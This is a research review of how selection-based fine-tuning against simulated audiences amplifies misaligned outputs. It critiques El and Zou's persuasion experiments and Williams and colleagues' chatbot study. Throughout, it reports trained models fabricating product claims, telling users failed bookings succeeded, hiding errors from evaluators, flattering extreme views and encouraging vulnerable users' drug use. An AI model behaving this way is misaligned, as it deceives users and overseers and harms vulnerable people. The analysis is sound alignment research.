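Even if misaligned outputs always beat honest ones, one round of best-of-two raises their share from p to 2p − p², which is less than double. So if the share of false pitches more than doubles in one round, selection can't fully explain it. Several rounds can still produce a large increase. When the evaluator ranks pitches by a fixed score, choosing the better of two winners is the same as choosing the best of the four original pitches, so T rounds of best-of-two amount to one round of best-of-2ᵀ. If false pitches always win, a 2% share becomes 4% after one round and 48% after five.

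Proposition 3.2 of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) relates the effect of best-of-n selection, for any n, to η(s), the proportion of misaligned outputs among those with score s. If η never falls as the score rises, selection amplifies misalignment, and a larger n amplifies it at least as much. Selection suppresses misalignment if η never rises with the score.

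The proof starts from the fact that the highest of n scores is below a value t only if all n scores are. The chance of this is the nth power of the chance for a single score, so winning scores tend to be higher than ordinary ones. Because the samples are independent and the selection considers only their scores, a winner with score s is misaligned with probability η(s), like any other output with that score. The misalignment rate after selection is therefore the average of η over the winning scores. If η increases with the score, this average is higher than the rate before selection.

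For example, suppose 1% of pitches in the lowest-scoring third are false, 2% in the middle third and 3% in the top third, for an average of 2%. The higher-scoring of two random pitches comes from these thirds with probabilities 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, so 2.4% of selected pitches are false. With 16 pitches, the highest-scoring one almost always comes from the top third, so about 3.0% of selected pitches are false. Sampling more pitches cannot raise this share above 3%, because only 3% of pitches in the top third are false.

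If η is flat, selection has no effect on the share of misaligned outputs. Africa and Mani estimated that η was nearly flat in most of their experiments, so selection probably explains little of the change they measured.

Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, because η can also fall and then rise. Suppose 3.5% of the pitches in the lower-scoring half contain clumsy lies, 5% of those in the top twentieth contain very good lies, and the rest are honest, so 2% of all pitches are again false. Choosing the best of four lowers the share of false pitches to 1.1%, but choosing the best of 16 raises it to 2.8%. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that true quality under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. As printed, their theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which is too broad, because the misalignment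 rate can turn twice if η rises, falls and rises again. The result holds when η turns only once, as in this example. Either way, a test with a small n can't show that a large n is safe.

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition that doesn't depend on the shape of η. Let U be the proportion of fresh samples that score no higher than a given output, and let g be 1 for misaligned outputs and 0 for others. The share of misaligned outputs changes by n × Cov(g, Uⁿ⁻¹), where Cov is the covariance over the model's original outputs. As n grows, only outputs near the top of the ranking contribute.

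They also tested whether reward models prefer sycophantic answers. The prompts were factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. On those prompts, best-of-n selection from an ordinary chat model's answers made agreement more common as n grew, and on the rest it made agreement less common. This is good evidence that the difference in average scores predicts whether selection will increase or reduce sycophancy. It's weaker evidence about how often reward models favour sycophancy in practice, because the model was told whether to agree with or correct the user in the responses they compared.

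### How far the model moves

Developers often measure how far selection moves a model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each response the new model writes, take the logarithm of how many times likelier it is under the new model than under the old one, then average. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

This is 0.19 nats for n = 2 and 1.84 nats for n = 16. Many papers treated the formula as exact until Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one with a higher reward than the other. However large n is, selection can at most make the higher-reward output certain, a shift of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula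 is nearly exact when each response is so unlikely that the same one almost never appears twice among the n samples, which is usual for long texts.

A rare behaviour can change a lot even when the divergence is small. Doubling the share of false pitches from 2% to 4%, with everything else in the same proportions, takes a divergence of less than 0.01 nats. The bound limits the change in the whole distribution, and misaligned outputs may be a very small part of it. It also applies only to the distribution that training aims at, and fine-tuning can move the model in other ways unrelated to the selection.

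### Hard prompts

The acceptance ratio depends on how often the evaluator accepts the model's other answers. Suppose a model produces an exploit, such as a confident bluff, in 1% of its answers, and the evaluator accepts it 60% of the time on both hard and easy prompts. On hard prompts, where the evaluator accepts only 5% of other answers, the ratio is 12 and the exploit makes up 11% of the kept set. On easy prompts, where the evaluator accepts 80% of other answers, the ratio is 0.75 and the exploit's share falls from 1% to just under 0.8%.

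If half the prompts are hard, half are easy, and the developer keeps every accepted answer, most of the kept answers come from easy prompts and the exploit makes up only 1.4% of the kept set. A developer might give the two kinds of prompt equal weight so that the model learns more from hard ones, but this raises the exploit's share to 5.8%.

Later rounds depend on what the model learns from the honest answers. If it learned to solve the hard prompts, the acceptance rate for honest answers would rise and the exploit would lose its advantage. But a bluff is probably easier to imitate on a new problem than a correct solution is. Chaudhry's counting-puzzle model improved only modestly on new puzzles after training on its own correct solutions.

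Chenyu Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gives a limit on how far a judge can overstate a model's success. The share of answers the judge accepts minus the share that are correct can't exceed the share that are wrong, because only wrong answers can inflate the count. Zhou used preference optimization, not RFT, to train a 4-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, with the model's own verdicts on its answers as the signal. When the answer format suppressed reasoning, only about 20% of answers were correct, but after training the judge accepted 94%. The gap of 74 percentage points was close to the limit of 79. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% correct, and the gap after training was only 9 points.

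"Hard" here means hard for the particular model. On difficult competition problems, the same model got 64% right when it could reason, and the gap was again only 0.09, even before training. Zhou also found that wrong answers passed the judge under best-of-n selection without training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) reports exploitation only on hard prompts in reinforcement learning with model judges.

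### Hidden facts

An evaluator can't treat two outputs differently if they look the same to it. If the airline assistant hides a failed rebooking by saying the new ticket is on its way, it sends the same message it would send after a real success, so a simulated customer accepts it just as often.

Suppose the customer accepts 70% of success messages and 20% of failure reports. When a booking fails, a false success message is then 3.5 times as likely to be accepted as an honest failure report. If the assistant starts by lying about 5% of failures, exact training raises this to 16% after one round and 39% after two. The customer's preference is reasonable, since people want their flights rebooked, but the more the customer values success, the larger the ratio becomes.

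*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a general theory of training on partial observations. In its model, an evaluator sees only part of what an agent did, forms a belief about the rest, and judges the agent by the value it expects under that belief. For an agent with policy π, J(π) is the average true value of its work and J_obs(π) is the average value the evaluator perceives. Training on the evaluator's judgments maximizes J_obs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) calls the difference J_obs(π) − J(π) the evaluation error.

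Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error of a piece of work as the amount by which its perceived value exceeds its true value, or zero if it doesn't. An agent shows deceptive inflation, compared with a reference agent, if its average overestimation error and its J_obs are both higher, meaning that the evaluator overrates its work more and also rates it higher overall. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

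A second failure is overjustification, in which the agent gets the evaluator to underestimate its work less but does less valuable work as a result. The main theorem compares an agent that maximizes J with one that maximizes J_obs, assuming neither maximizes both. If the same events always produce the same observations, the agent that maximizes J_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

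The paper's main example is an agent that installs graphics card software and can suppress its error messages. The evaluator reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention the second of two packages, the evaluator thinks the agent either skipped it or hid a failed installation. An evaluator who rarely suspects a hidden failure will rate a log that omits the package above one that shows an error, and training then favours hiding errors. In a small simulation, the agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

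However, more suspicion isn't always better. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default. An evaluator who distrusts this silence gives the agent an incentive for overjustification, in this case printing a long log that nobody wants to read.

An evaluator who knew exactly how the assistant behaves and reasoned perfectly from that would judge its average performance correctly, even without seeing the details. A simulated customer with a fixed prompt falls far short of this, because its trust in success messages stays the same when the share of failures the assistant lies about rises from 5% to 39%.

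The theorem describes agents that fully maximize the evaluator's judgment, so it doesn't predict the result of one or two rounds of RFT. For that, we can use the odds rule, which predicts a shift in the same direction whenever the evaluator is more likely to accept a false success message than an honest failure report.

*RLHS* (2025) distinguishes hidden facts from a related problem, in which people misjudge what will happen after the conversation ends. The effect on selection is the same, because two recommendations that look equally good at the time have the same acceptance rate, even if one of them turns out badly a month later.

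### Vulnerable minorities

Because RFT compares responses to the same prompt, the odds rule applies to each prompt separately. If the prompts reveal something about the user and the evaluator plays that user, each kind of user has its own acceptance ratio.

Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies encourage a bad habit. Most users accept 10% of these replies and 50% of the others. But 2% of users are vulnerable, and they accept 90% of the encouraging replies and 45% of the others. The ratio is 0.2 for most users and 2 for the vulnerable ones. With one kept reply per prompt and an exact fit, the shares of encouraging replies are:

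| | Start | 1 round | 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable users | 5% | 9.5% | 98% |
| Other users | 5% | 1.0% | nearly 0% |
| All users | 5% | 1.2% | 2.0% |

The average over all users appears to improve, although almost every reply to a vulnerable user now encourages the habit. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model learned this kind of targeting when 2% of users were vulnerable.

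By contrast, if the same 20 personas judge every reply and represent users in general, usually at most one of them will be vulnerable. The majority rejects most encouraging replies, including those to vulnerable users, and the minority's tastes have little influence on which replies are kept.

When most of the panel shares a preference for false pitches, a vote can strengthen it. Suppose three shoppers judge independently, and each accepts 60% of false pitches and 50% of honest ones. A single shopper accepts false pitches 1.2 times as often as honest ones. The ratio rises to 1.3 if a majority must accept, and to 1.7 if all three must. Requiring unanimity therefore keeps fewer pitches, and a larger share of them are false. The same rule would lower the share of false pitches if each shopper were more likely to accept honest ones.

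Zhou proves a related result for judges that all respond to how plausible an answer looks. If a wrong answer is plausible enough that every judge almost always accepts it, the panel will almost always accept it too. This holds for any voting rule that follows unanimous votes and in which an extra vote to accept never counts against an answer. In the mathematics experiment, a panel of three judges from different model families accepted an answer only if all three did. The panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards, although only one of the judges was used in training.

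### What selection cannot amplify

If the model never produces a particular misaligned output, that output's share stays at zero whatever the acceptance ratio. RFT therefore won't exploit even a serious weakness in the evaluator if no sample triggers it. Lyu and colleagues found that only 19 of 174,760 responses from their untrained model matched any of 14 known patterns for fooling judges.

In practice, "never" depends on how many samples the developer draws. Eight pitches for each of 2,000 products make 16,000 samples. A trick that the model uses once in 1,000 pitches will appear about 16 times. One that it uses once in 100,000 has only a 15% chance of appearing; otherwise, the kept set contains no example of it. Drawing 64 pitches per product raises that chance to 72%. If the trick then appears once and wins its comparison, it is one of the 2,000 kept pitches, which is 50 times its original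 share.

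## The sales, election and social media experiments

El and Zou's *Moloch's Bargain*, which appeared in October 2025 and at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is a widely discussed test of RFT against simulated audiences. They trained two open models to win over shoppers, voters and social media users, all simulated by GPT-4o-mini. Training usually raised the models' win rates, and in most comparisons it also increased misaligned outputs. The title refers to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that uses Moloch, a god said to have demanded child sacrifice, as a symbol of competition that ends up hurting everyone.

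The increase in populist campaign speeches looks real. The evidence for the other behaviours is weaker than the abstract suggests, and the most striking number comes from a variant of RFT.

### Three tasks

El and Zou tested two tasks besides writing sales pitches for Amazon products. In the election task, the model turned a congressional candidate's biography into a short campaign speech, and in the social media task, it turned a news article from CNN or the Daily Mail into a post. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing. In all three prompts, El and Zou told the model to be accurate. For example, they told it to write a social media post "aimed at getting the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

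The models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Selection worked as it did for the pitches. Twenty personas, mostly film characters, voted on two candidates per item and wrote down their thoughts about each pair. They couldn't reject both candidates, because the shopper's prompt stated that they would buy one of the two. Training made a single pass over the winners, in 64 updates of 16 examples each.

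For each test item, simulated users chose between the outputs of a trained model and its untrained version. The win-rate gain is the trained model's win rate minus 50%, in percentage points. Separately, GPT-4o checked every output for particular kinds of misalignment. El and Zou call each check a probe.

### Text feedback

A shopper might explain that one pitch felt pushy, or that the other finally mentioned the battery. RFT discards these comments and keeps only the vote. El and Zou also tried a variant, text feedback, which trains the model on the favourite pitch as before but also trains it to predict what each of the 20 shoppers wrote about the pair. With x for the product description, y₁ and y₂ for the pitches and tᵢ for the thoughts of shopper i, the loss is

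L_text(θ) = L(θ) − λ × (the average over products of Σ log π_θ(tᵢ | x, y₁, y₂))

where L(θ) is the RFT loss, the sum runs over the 20 shoppers, and λ is the weight on the prediction task, which they set to 1.

Learning to predict the comments is meant to help the model anticipate complaints and write pitches that avoid them. The loss does not require this, so any benefit to the pitches has to carry over through the weights that the two tasks share.

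The formula has 20 prediction terms for every imitation term, so if the code follows it, much of the training signal comes from text written by GPT-4o-mini, and the model may be learning to write like GPT-4o-mini. Text feedback also gives misaligned outputs a second way to influence training. If several shoppers admire a false claim in the losing pitch, RFT drops that pitch, but text feedback still trains the model to predict their admiration. The odds rule therefore doesn't apply to text feedback as it does to RFT.

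### Results by model and method

Each row of the table compares one trained model with its untrained version.

| Task | Model | Method | Win-rate gain (points) | Misrepresentation (sales) or disinformation (other tasks) | Populism (elections) or unsafe encouragement (social media) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | RFT | +0.08 | 0.91% → 1.43% | – |
| Sales | Qwen | Text feedback | +0.52 | 0.91% → 1.27% | – |
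| Sales | Llama | RFT | +6.26 | 2.28% → 2.41% | – |
| Sales | Llama | Text feedback | +5.93 | 2.28% → 2.60% | – |
| Elections | Qwen | RFT | +2.41 | 5.70% → 6.97% | 26.69% → 30.01% |
| Elections | Qwen | Text feedback | +3.04 | 5.70% → 7.23% | 26.69% → 29.87% |
| Elections | Llama | RFT | +4.16 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.45% |
| Elections | Llama | Text feedback | +4.87 | 5.08% → 6.41% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
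| Social media | Qwen | RFT | +5.44 | 1.66% → 3.97% | 1.60% → 1.69% |
| Social media | Qwen | Text feedback | +7.51 | 1.66% → 4.79% | 1.60% → 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | RFT | +2.82 | 7.78% → 6.64% | 0.98% → 1.24% |
| Social media | Llama | Text feedback | +2.43 | 7.78% → 5.53% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

If an audience ranked pitches consistently, the better of two pitches would beat a new third pitch two-thirds of the time. A model that perfectly reproduced its kept pitches would therefore gain about 16.7 points. The largest gain in the table is less than half of that, and Qwen gained almost nothing in sales.

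Misaligned outputs increased in 18 of the 20 comparisons. The two exceptions were Llama's social media results, where disinformation decreased with both methods while the posts became more popular.

The sales results fit poorly with El and Zou's description of their results as a bargain in which models become more successful but less aligned. Qwen under RFT had the largest relative rise in misrepresentation, 57%, but no real gain in sales. Sales rose most for Llama under RFT, with about one more flagged pitch in 1,024.

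False claims are also too rare to explain Llama's success. GPT-4o flagged 2.6% of Llama's pitches after text feedback. Even if all of these had beaten their rivals, rather than the half expected by chance, they would have accounted for only 1.3 points of the 5.9-point gain. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that GPT-4o did not flag.

In support of the bargain, El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between win-rate gains and misalignment in eight of ten combinations of model and probe. But each correlation is calculated from only three points, one for each of the two training methods and one for the untrained baseline, which is zero on both measures by definition. If both trained models increased on both measures, the correlation will usually look strong.

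### The numbers in the abstract

The abstract reports a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. RFT raised sales by 6.3 points and misrepresentation by 5.7%, while text feedback raised sales by 5.9 points and misrepresentation by 14.0%.

For elections, the abstract combines a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The vote gain comes from Llama with text feedback, while the other two figures come from Qwen with RFT, which gained only 2.4 points. With text feedback, Llama's disinformation rose by 26.2% and its populist rhetoric by 8.5%, so the abstract's figures are too low for the disinformation that accompanied the 4.9% gain and too high for the populism.

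Only the social media figures all come from one trained model, Qwen with text feedback. Its engagement rose by 7.5%, its disinformation by 188.6% and its promotion of harmful behaviour by 16.3%. Under RFT, Qwen's disinformation rose by 139.2%. The ICML listing for El and Zou has the same combinations of figures.

The term "increase in sales" also overstates what was measured. The shoppers had to buy one of two pitched products, so a better pitch could take a purchase from the other product but couldn't increase the total number of purchases. The 56.3% win rate therefore doesn't measure how much more a retailer would sell.

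One reader of a post about El and Zou on the linguistics blog Language Log complained about the "spurious precision" of the social media figures. The 188.6% increase was from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. The education company deeplearning.ai gave absolute rates and win rates for Qwen with text feedback throughout its summary, *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment*, which avoided most of these problems. Its main criticism was that a few personas played by a language model are a poor substitute for large human audiences.

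The average changes in the main results understate the effects because they mistakenly include the zeros for the untrained models. Misrepresentation appears to have risen by 19.4% on average, but the average for the four trained models was 29.1%.

### A second audience

El and Zou repeated the training with their second set of personas, the demographic profiles. Win rates rose in all 12 comparisons, by 2.4 to 8.8 points, and this time Qwen's sales pitches improved too. Misalignment changed less consistently. The table gives the average relative change over both models and both methods.

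| Probe | Film characters | Demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism (elections) | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation (elections) | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Disinformation (social media) | +71.1% | +9.2% |
| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | +22.1% | −5.7% |

The 9.2% figure for Qwen with text feedback averages three decreases and one large increase. Under RFT, Qwen's social media disinformation fell by 11.9%, whereas it had more than doubled with the film characters.

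El and Zou conclude that populism and misrepresentation rise robustly, and that the other behaviours depend on the audience. They suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to most people, while disinformation may appeal to particular worldviews that a biography conveys but a demographic profile doesn't. That is possible, but many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance.

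### How much could be chance

The standard deviations in the results come from running each probe three times. They measure how consistently GPT-4o judges one trained model's outputs, not how much the results would change with other outputs or another training run.

The reported standard deviation for Qwen's 188.6% rise is only 2.1%, but a new sample from the untrained model could easily have contained 13 or 21 flagged posts instead of 17. With the same 49 flagged posts after training, the rise would then have been about 280% or 130%.

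The second audience provides a more direct check. The audience does not affect how an untrained model writes, so each model has two baselines, which should differ only by chance unless something else in the setup changed. Untrained Qwen's rate of social media disinformation was 1.66% in one set of results and 2.70% in the other. After text feedback it was 4.79% in both, a rise of 188.6% with one audience and 77.4% with the other. Untrained Llama used populist language in 23.0% of its speeches in one set and 20.9% in the other, a larger difference than either training method made with the film characters.

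Most individual changes in the main table could be due to chance if we treat the outputs as independent samples. For example, Qwen's misrepresentation under RFT rose from about 9 pitches to 15. A comparison matched by product or candidate could detect smaller changes. The clearest exception is Qwen's social media disinformation, which rose so much under both methods that sampling error alone probably doesn't explain it. Under RFT it more than doubled, which exceeds the limit for one round of best-of-two selection, although sampling error could explain the excess.

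The rise in misrepresentation is less well established than the rise in populism. Averaged over both models and audiences, RFT raised populism by a little over three percentage points, more than three times the sampling error. It raised misrepresentation by 0.25 points, with a sampling error of about 0.3. Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons across the two methods, but comparisons that share a baseline aren't independent, and most of the increases were tiny.

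These calculations leave out variation between training runs. El and Zou report a single set of results for each combination of task, model, method and audience. One fine-tuning run takes one or two hours on a single GPU, so several repeats would have been feasible. They also don't report results for a model trained on a randomly chosen pitch from each pair, although Africa and Mani found that training on a model's own outputs can change misalignment even without selection.

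### What the probes count

The disinformation probe flags any output with a number or quantitative claim that isn't in the source. In El and Zou's example, an article reports at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The RFT model's post repeats the figure, while the text-feedback model's post gives 80. The probe is well suited to errors like this one, but it misses a speech that invents a military career without adding a number, and it flags a post that correctly adds Quetta's population. Llama's lower rate on social media may mean that it invented less or only that it used fewer figures.

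The misrepresentation probe uses the language of US consumer law to test whether a pitch would "recommend, instruct, justify, or minimize" unfair or deceptive conduct. Read literally, this describes a pitch that encourages someone to deceive customers, and it less clearly covers a pitch that invents a feature. El and Zou certainly intend it to cover invented features. In their example, the text-feedback model described a Garmin watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description doesn't mention silicone. The RFT model wrote only of "high-quality materials", which El and Zou treat as a grey area.

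For populism, GPT-4o checked for charged phrases such as "take back" and "fight for the people". In one pair of speeches, the untrained model described a candidate as a defender of the Constitution, while the RFT model described the candidate as standing against "the radical progressive left's assault" on it. El and Zou accept that populism can express genuine public feeling, but they count it as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues, erodes trust in institutions and divides people into camps. The increase in populism is the best supported of the increases, but its status as misalignment is the most open to dispute, since many campaign managers would disagree with that label and the prompt asked for a compelling speech.

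To validate the probes, El and Zou labelled 20 outputs for each by hand. Four of the five probes had F1 scores of 0.89 to 0.91. (F1 combines the share of flagged outputs that are real cases with the share of real cases that are flagged, and its maximum is 1.) The fifth, for unsafe encouragement, scored 0.75 because it missed four of the ten real cases.

Twenty balanced examples are a weak test of a probe for rare behaviour. The tallies correspond to ten real cases and ten clean outputs per probe, whereas GPT-4o flagged only about one in a hundred of untrained Qwen's pitches. A probe that wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean pitches would most likely flag none of the ten clean examples, yet its errors could account for about five of Qwen's nine flagged pitches. The populism probe wrongly flagged two of its ten clean speeches. If it wrongly flagged clean speeches at that rate throughout, most of the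 speeches it flagged would be false alarms, but ten speeches are too few to estimate the rate.

### The test with people

El and Zou also tested whether real people preferred the trained model's pitches. They recruited 40 participants online and excluded two who failed attention checks. Each participant saw about 25 pairs of pitches, one by the untrained model and one by the trained model (Llama with text feedback), and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. Across 49 products, participants chose the trained model's pitch 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, compared with 55.9% in the simulation.

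The reported p-value of about 0.00016 assumes that all 925 choices are independent, but about 19 people judged each pair and each person judged many pairs. If one pitch is plainly better written, most of the 19 will prefer it, so their choices provide much less information than choices on 19 separate pairs would. A correlation of about 0.15 between two people's choices on the same pair would raise the p-value above 0.05. Even if all the choices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 59%, so the close match with the simulation is partly luck.

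The result still makes it more likely than not that the gain carries over to people, but it provides very little evidence about whether people reward deception. At a rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 pitches from the trained model would have contained a misrepresentation, and the test didn't compare false pitches with honest ones. The test also didn't cover RFT, election speeches or social media posts.

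### Limits that El and Zou acknowledge

El and Zou would like larger and more diverse audiences, and they note that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish invented facts. They also warn that no set of probes will catch every kind of misalignment. They did not test GRPO or DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses). In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) have since used GRPO in a related setting and found much larger increases in fabrication.

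A smaller extension used GPT-4o-mini as the writer as well as the audience. OpenAI's fine-tuning service rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted sales and social media. RFT raised win rates in both, by 1.7 to 8.1 points depending on the task and audience. With film characters as the audience, text feedback did worse than RFT on both tasks, and the social media posts from the model trained with it lost to the untrained model's. El and Zou report no misalignment rates for these models.

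Their abstract emphasizes that misalignment appeared even though the prompts asked for truthful outputs. The experiments had no comparison without this request, so they can't show how much it helped. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) reports such a comparison for competing merchant agents that had no extra training. Under pressure to win, the agents fabricated product attributes in 82% to 99% of cases without an honesty instruction and in 43% to 93% with one, depending on the model and the wording. Of the wordings tested, only a warning about a reputation penalty helped substantially, and only on the stronger models.

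### Related experiments

The closest later studies change the training method or leave training out, so they are not replications. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer-service agents whose employer's interests conflict with the customer's. After supervised fine-tuning or DPO to favour the business, Qwen3.5-27B's deception rate rose from 21% to between 23% and 25%. The confidence intervals are wide, so this too is only weak evidence of a small increase.

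Competition can also produce false claims without any training. In *Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), agents rewrote the descriptions of real data tools over many rounds, solely to get other agents to select them more often. All five models tested added claims that their tools mostly couldn't fulfil. On Amazon tools, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash ended with 4.7 claims per description that contradicted their own evidence, while those running on the other four models had at most 0.8. Because models can differ this much, the results for Qwen and Llama may not generalize to other models. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents that revised their strategies only to win also drifted towards deception.

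But competition doesn't always reward harmful behaviour. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), ten agents competed for karma, the points that Reddit users give to posts. The agents that made the fewest harmful choices finished at the top, and nine of the ten would have earned more karma without their harmful choices. An audience like this one has an acceptance ratio below one for harmful content, so RFT against it should make harmful content rarer.

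## Experiments on chatbot users and political persuasion

El and Zou trained for a single round, and their personas were not instructed to favor false claims. Williams and colleagues had published a much harsher test almost a year earlier, in November 2024. They trained chatbots over repeated rounds on ratings from simulated users, many of whom liked replies that encouraged them to drink, steal or use drugs. The chatbots mostly gave sensible advice at first, but learned to encourage these behaviors instead.

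The main runs used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) instead of RFT. KTO trains on responses labelled good or bad and makes the bad ones less likely. The researchers first tried a form of iterated RFT, which gave similar results but converged more slowly and less reliably.

### Four settings

In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as gambling, smoking or violent anger and hopes the chatbot will approve of giving in to it. One user is a pharmacist with a lottery habit who is thinking of selling medicine from work to buy more tickets. The chatbot also sees details such as the user's age, job, history and character traits, presented as notes from earlier conversations. It replies once, and the user rates the reply.

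In the booking setting, the chatbot tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. The error message includes an instruction to stop suggesting the booking.

In the third setting, undecided users ask for advice on whether to do something risky, such as skipping their medication. Another model estimates from the chatbot's reply how likely the user is to go ahead. Users who go ahead have a good time in the simulation, which can raise their rating of the rest of the conversation. The researchers concede that this is unrealistic.

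In the political setting, users hold liberal, conservative, socialist or alt-right views. They ask what the chatbot thinks about an issue in words that reveal their own views, and they like it to agree with them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for the four settings. No run used the same situation twice, so a chatbot couldn't do well by memorizing replies to particular users.

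### From ratings to training data

The chatbot in the main runs was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The same model played the users, except in the risky-advice setting, where the researchers found it too unrealistic as a user and used GPT-4o-mini. They scored each reply by averaging the possible ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by the probability the simulated user gave to each. If it put 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9, the reply scored 8.4. These scores have far fewer ties than whole numbers, which helps when ranking hundreds of conversations.

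Real apps mostly collect thumbs up and thumbs down, and only from a few users. Language models were very bad at imitating such sparse feedback, so the researchers ranked the conversations by score, labelled the top sixteenth as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, and discarded the rest. Most runs had 160 conversations per topic in each round. For the four booking topics, that made 640 conversations, with 40 labelled thumbs up and 40 thumbs down. The researchers trained the chatbot on these examples with one pass of KTO, then used the updated chatbot to produce the next round's conversations. They continued until the ratings stopped rising.

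Each opening situation usually produced only one conversation, so the ranking compared replies to different users and partly selected for users who were easy to please. El and Zou's shoppers instead compared two pitches for the same product.

### What the chatbots learned

Before training, the chatbot behaved well except in some of the risky-advice conversations and on the political questions, where it already agreed with users a good deal. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of KTO and became more extreme as training continued. In the most harmful therapy topics, the share of replies to vulnerable users that GPT-4o-mini classified as harmful reached about 100%.

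The trained therapy chatbot told the pharmacist that the plan was clever and gave advice on how to avoid getting caught. In the political setting, the chatbot came to agree with even the most extreme views. In the risky-advice setting, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of what the user was considering, and many more simulated users went ahead with it.

The booking chatbot learned three ways to avoid reporting the error. Often it told the user that the booking had gone through. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. It also asked for more details, as if it had never tried to book. A filter that checks for false statements would catch only the first.

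The researchers also asked trained chatbots to write out their reasoning before replying, which they had not done during training. The reasoning usually justified the harmful reply as good for the user. In an extreme test, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain the user would die painfully from taking methamphetamine. Only one of 20 replies advised against the drug. Another chatbot wrote that it would leave out a booking error because "Mentioning the error is not helpful." Such text may not reflect how the model arrives at its reply, but it suggests that a developer who looks only for openly stated bad intentions would miss many cases.

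Harmful behaviour also rose clearly in three versions of Google's Gemma 2, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The researchers tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm rose no further than with one or two turns.

How far these results apply to real chatbots depends on their users. The researchers instructed the simulated users in the therapy setting to reward encouragement, so the evaluator's preference for harmful replies was part of the design. The experiment shows that training can lead a chatbot that starts out nearly harmless to find and exploit such a preference, but not how many real users have one. The booking result needs a weaker assumption, since any customer who can't see the error may be pleased to hear that the table is reserved.

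Williams and colleagues didn't test real users, which would have been expensive and ethically difficult. They point out that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful happened on some of the few platforms publicly known to optimize for user feedback. One was Chai, which discarded replies with low predicted engagement. Screenshots from the Chai case resemble the behaviour in the experiments. But companion apps also attract people in distress, so the pattern could have another cause.

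### The version with RFT

The researchers first called their original method expert iteration but later decided it was closer to ReST, an early form of RFT. In each round, they kept the highest-rated conversations, paired each chatbot reply with the conversation before it, and fine-tuned the current chatbot on those pairs.

The KTO version differs from the RFT version only in how it treats the lowest-scoring conversations. RFT drops them, while KTO trains the chatbot to make the replies in them less likely. In the booking setting, users tend to dislike honest reports of an error, so these reports often score lowest and KTO suppresses them directly. Under RFT, honest reports become rarer only as other replies take their place. This probably explains some of the difference in speed.

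The only evidence on RFT is that brief comparison, which gives no separate rates of harm. Williams and colleagues argue that the choice of method hardly matters because the flawed feedback is the cause. This is plausible for the direction of the change, but their own switch to KTO suggests that the method may affect the size of the change and the number of rounds it takes.

Selection alone could still change the chatbot quickly here. Keeping the top sixteenth of conversations can multiply a behaviour's share by up to 16 in one round. Suppose the assistant lies about 1 failed booking in 1,000 and every lie earns a top rating. If the chatbot learned to match the kept set exactly, lies would make up 1.6% of its replies about failed bookings after one round, 26% after two and all of them after three. El and Zou's single round could at most double a behaviour's share. This difference, together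 with the users' built-in preference for harmful replies, explains much of why Williams and colleagues saw large changes in their chatbots while El and Zou saw mostly small ones.

### When few users are vulnerable

In the first therapy runs, every user rewarded encouragement. This is implausible, since many people with an addiction would prefer honest support, so the researchers ran a mixture of two kinds of user. Vulnerable users, whom the notes described as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, rewarded approval of their harmful plans. The others, described as independent, rewarded replies that helped them change. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk on the study, Carroll contrasts this with the booking setting, where every user is open to deception because none of them can see the error.

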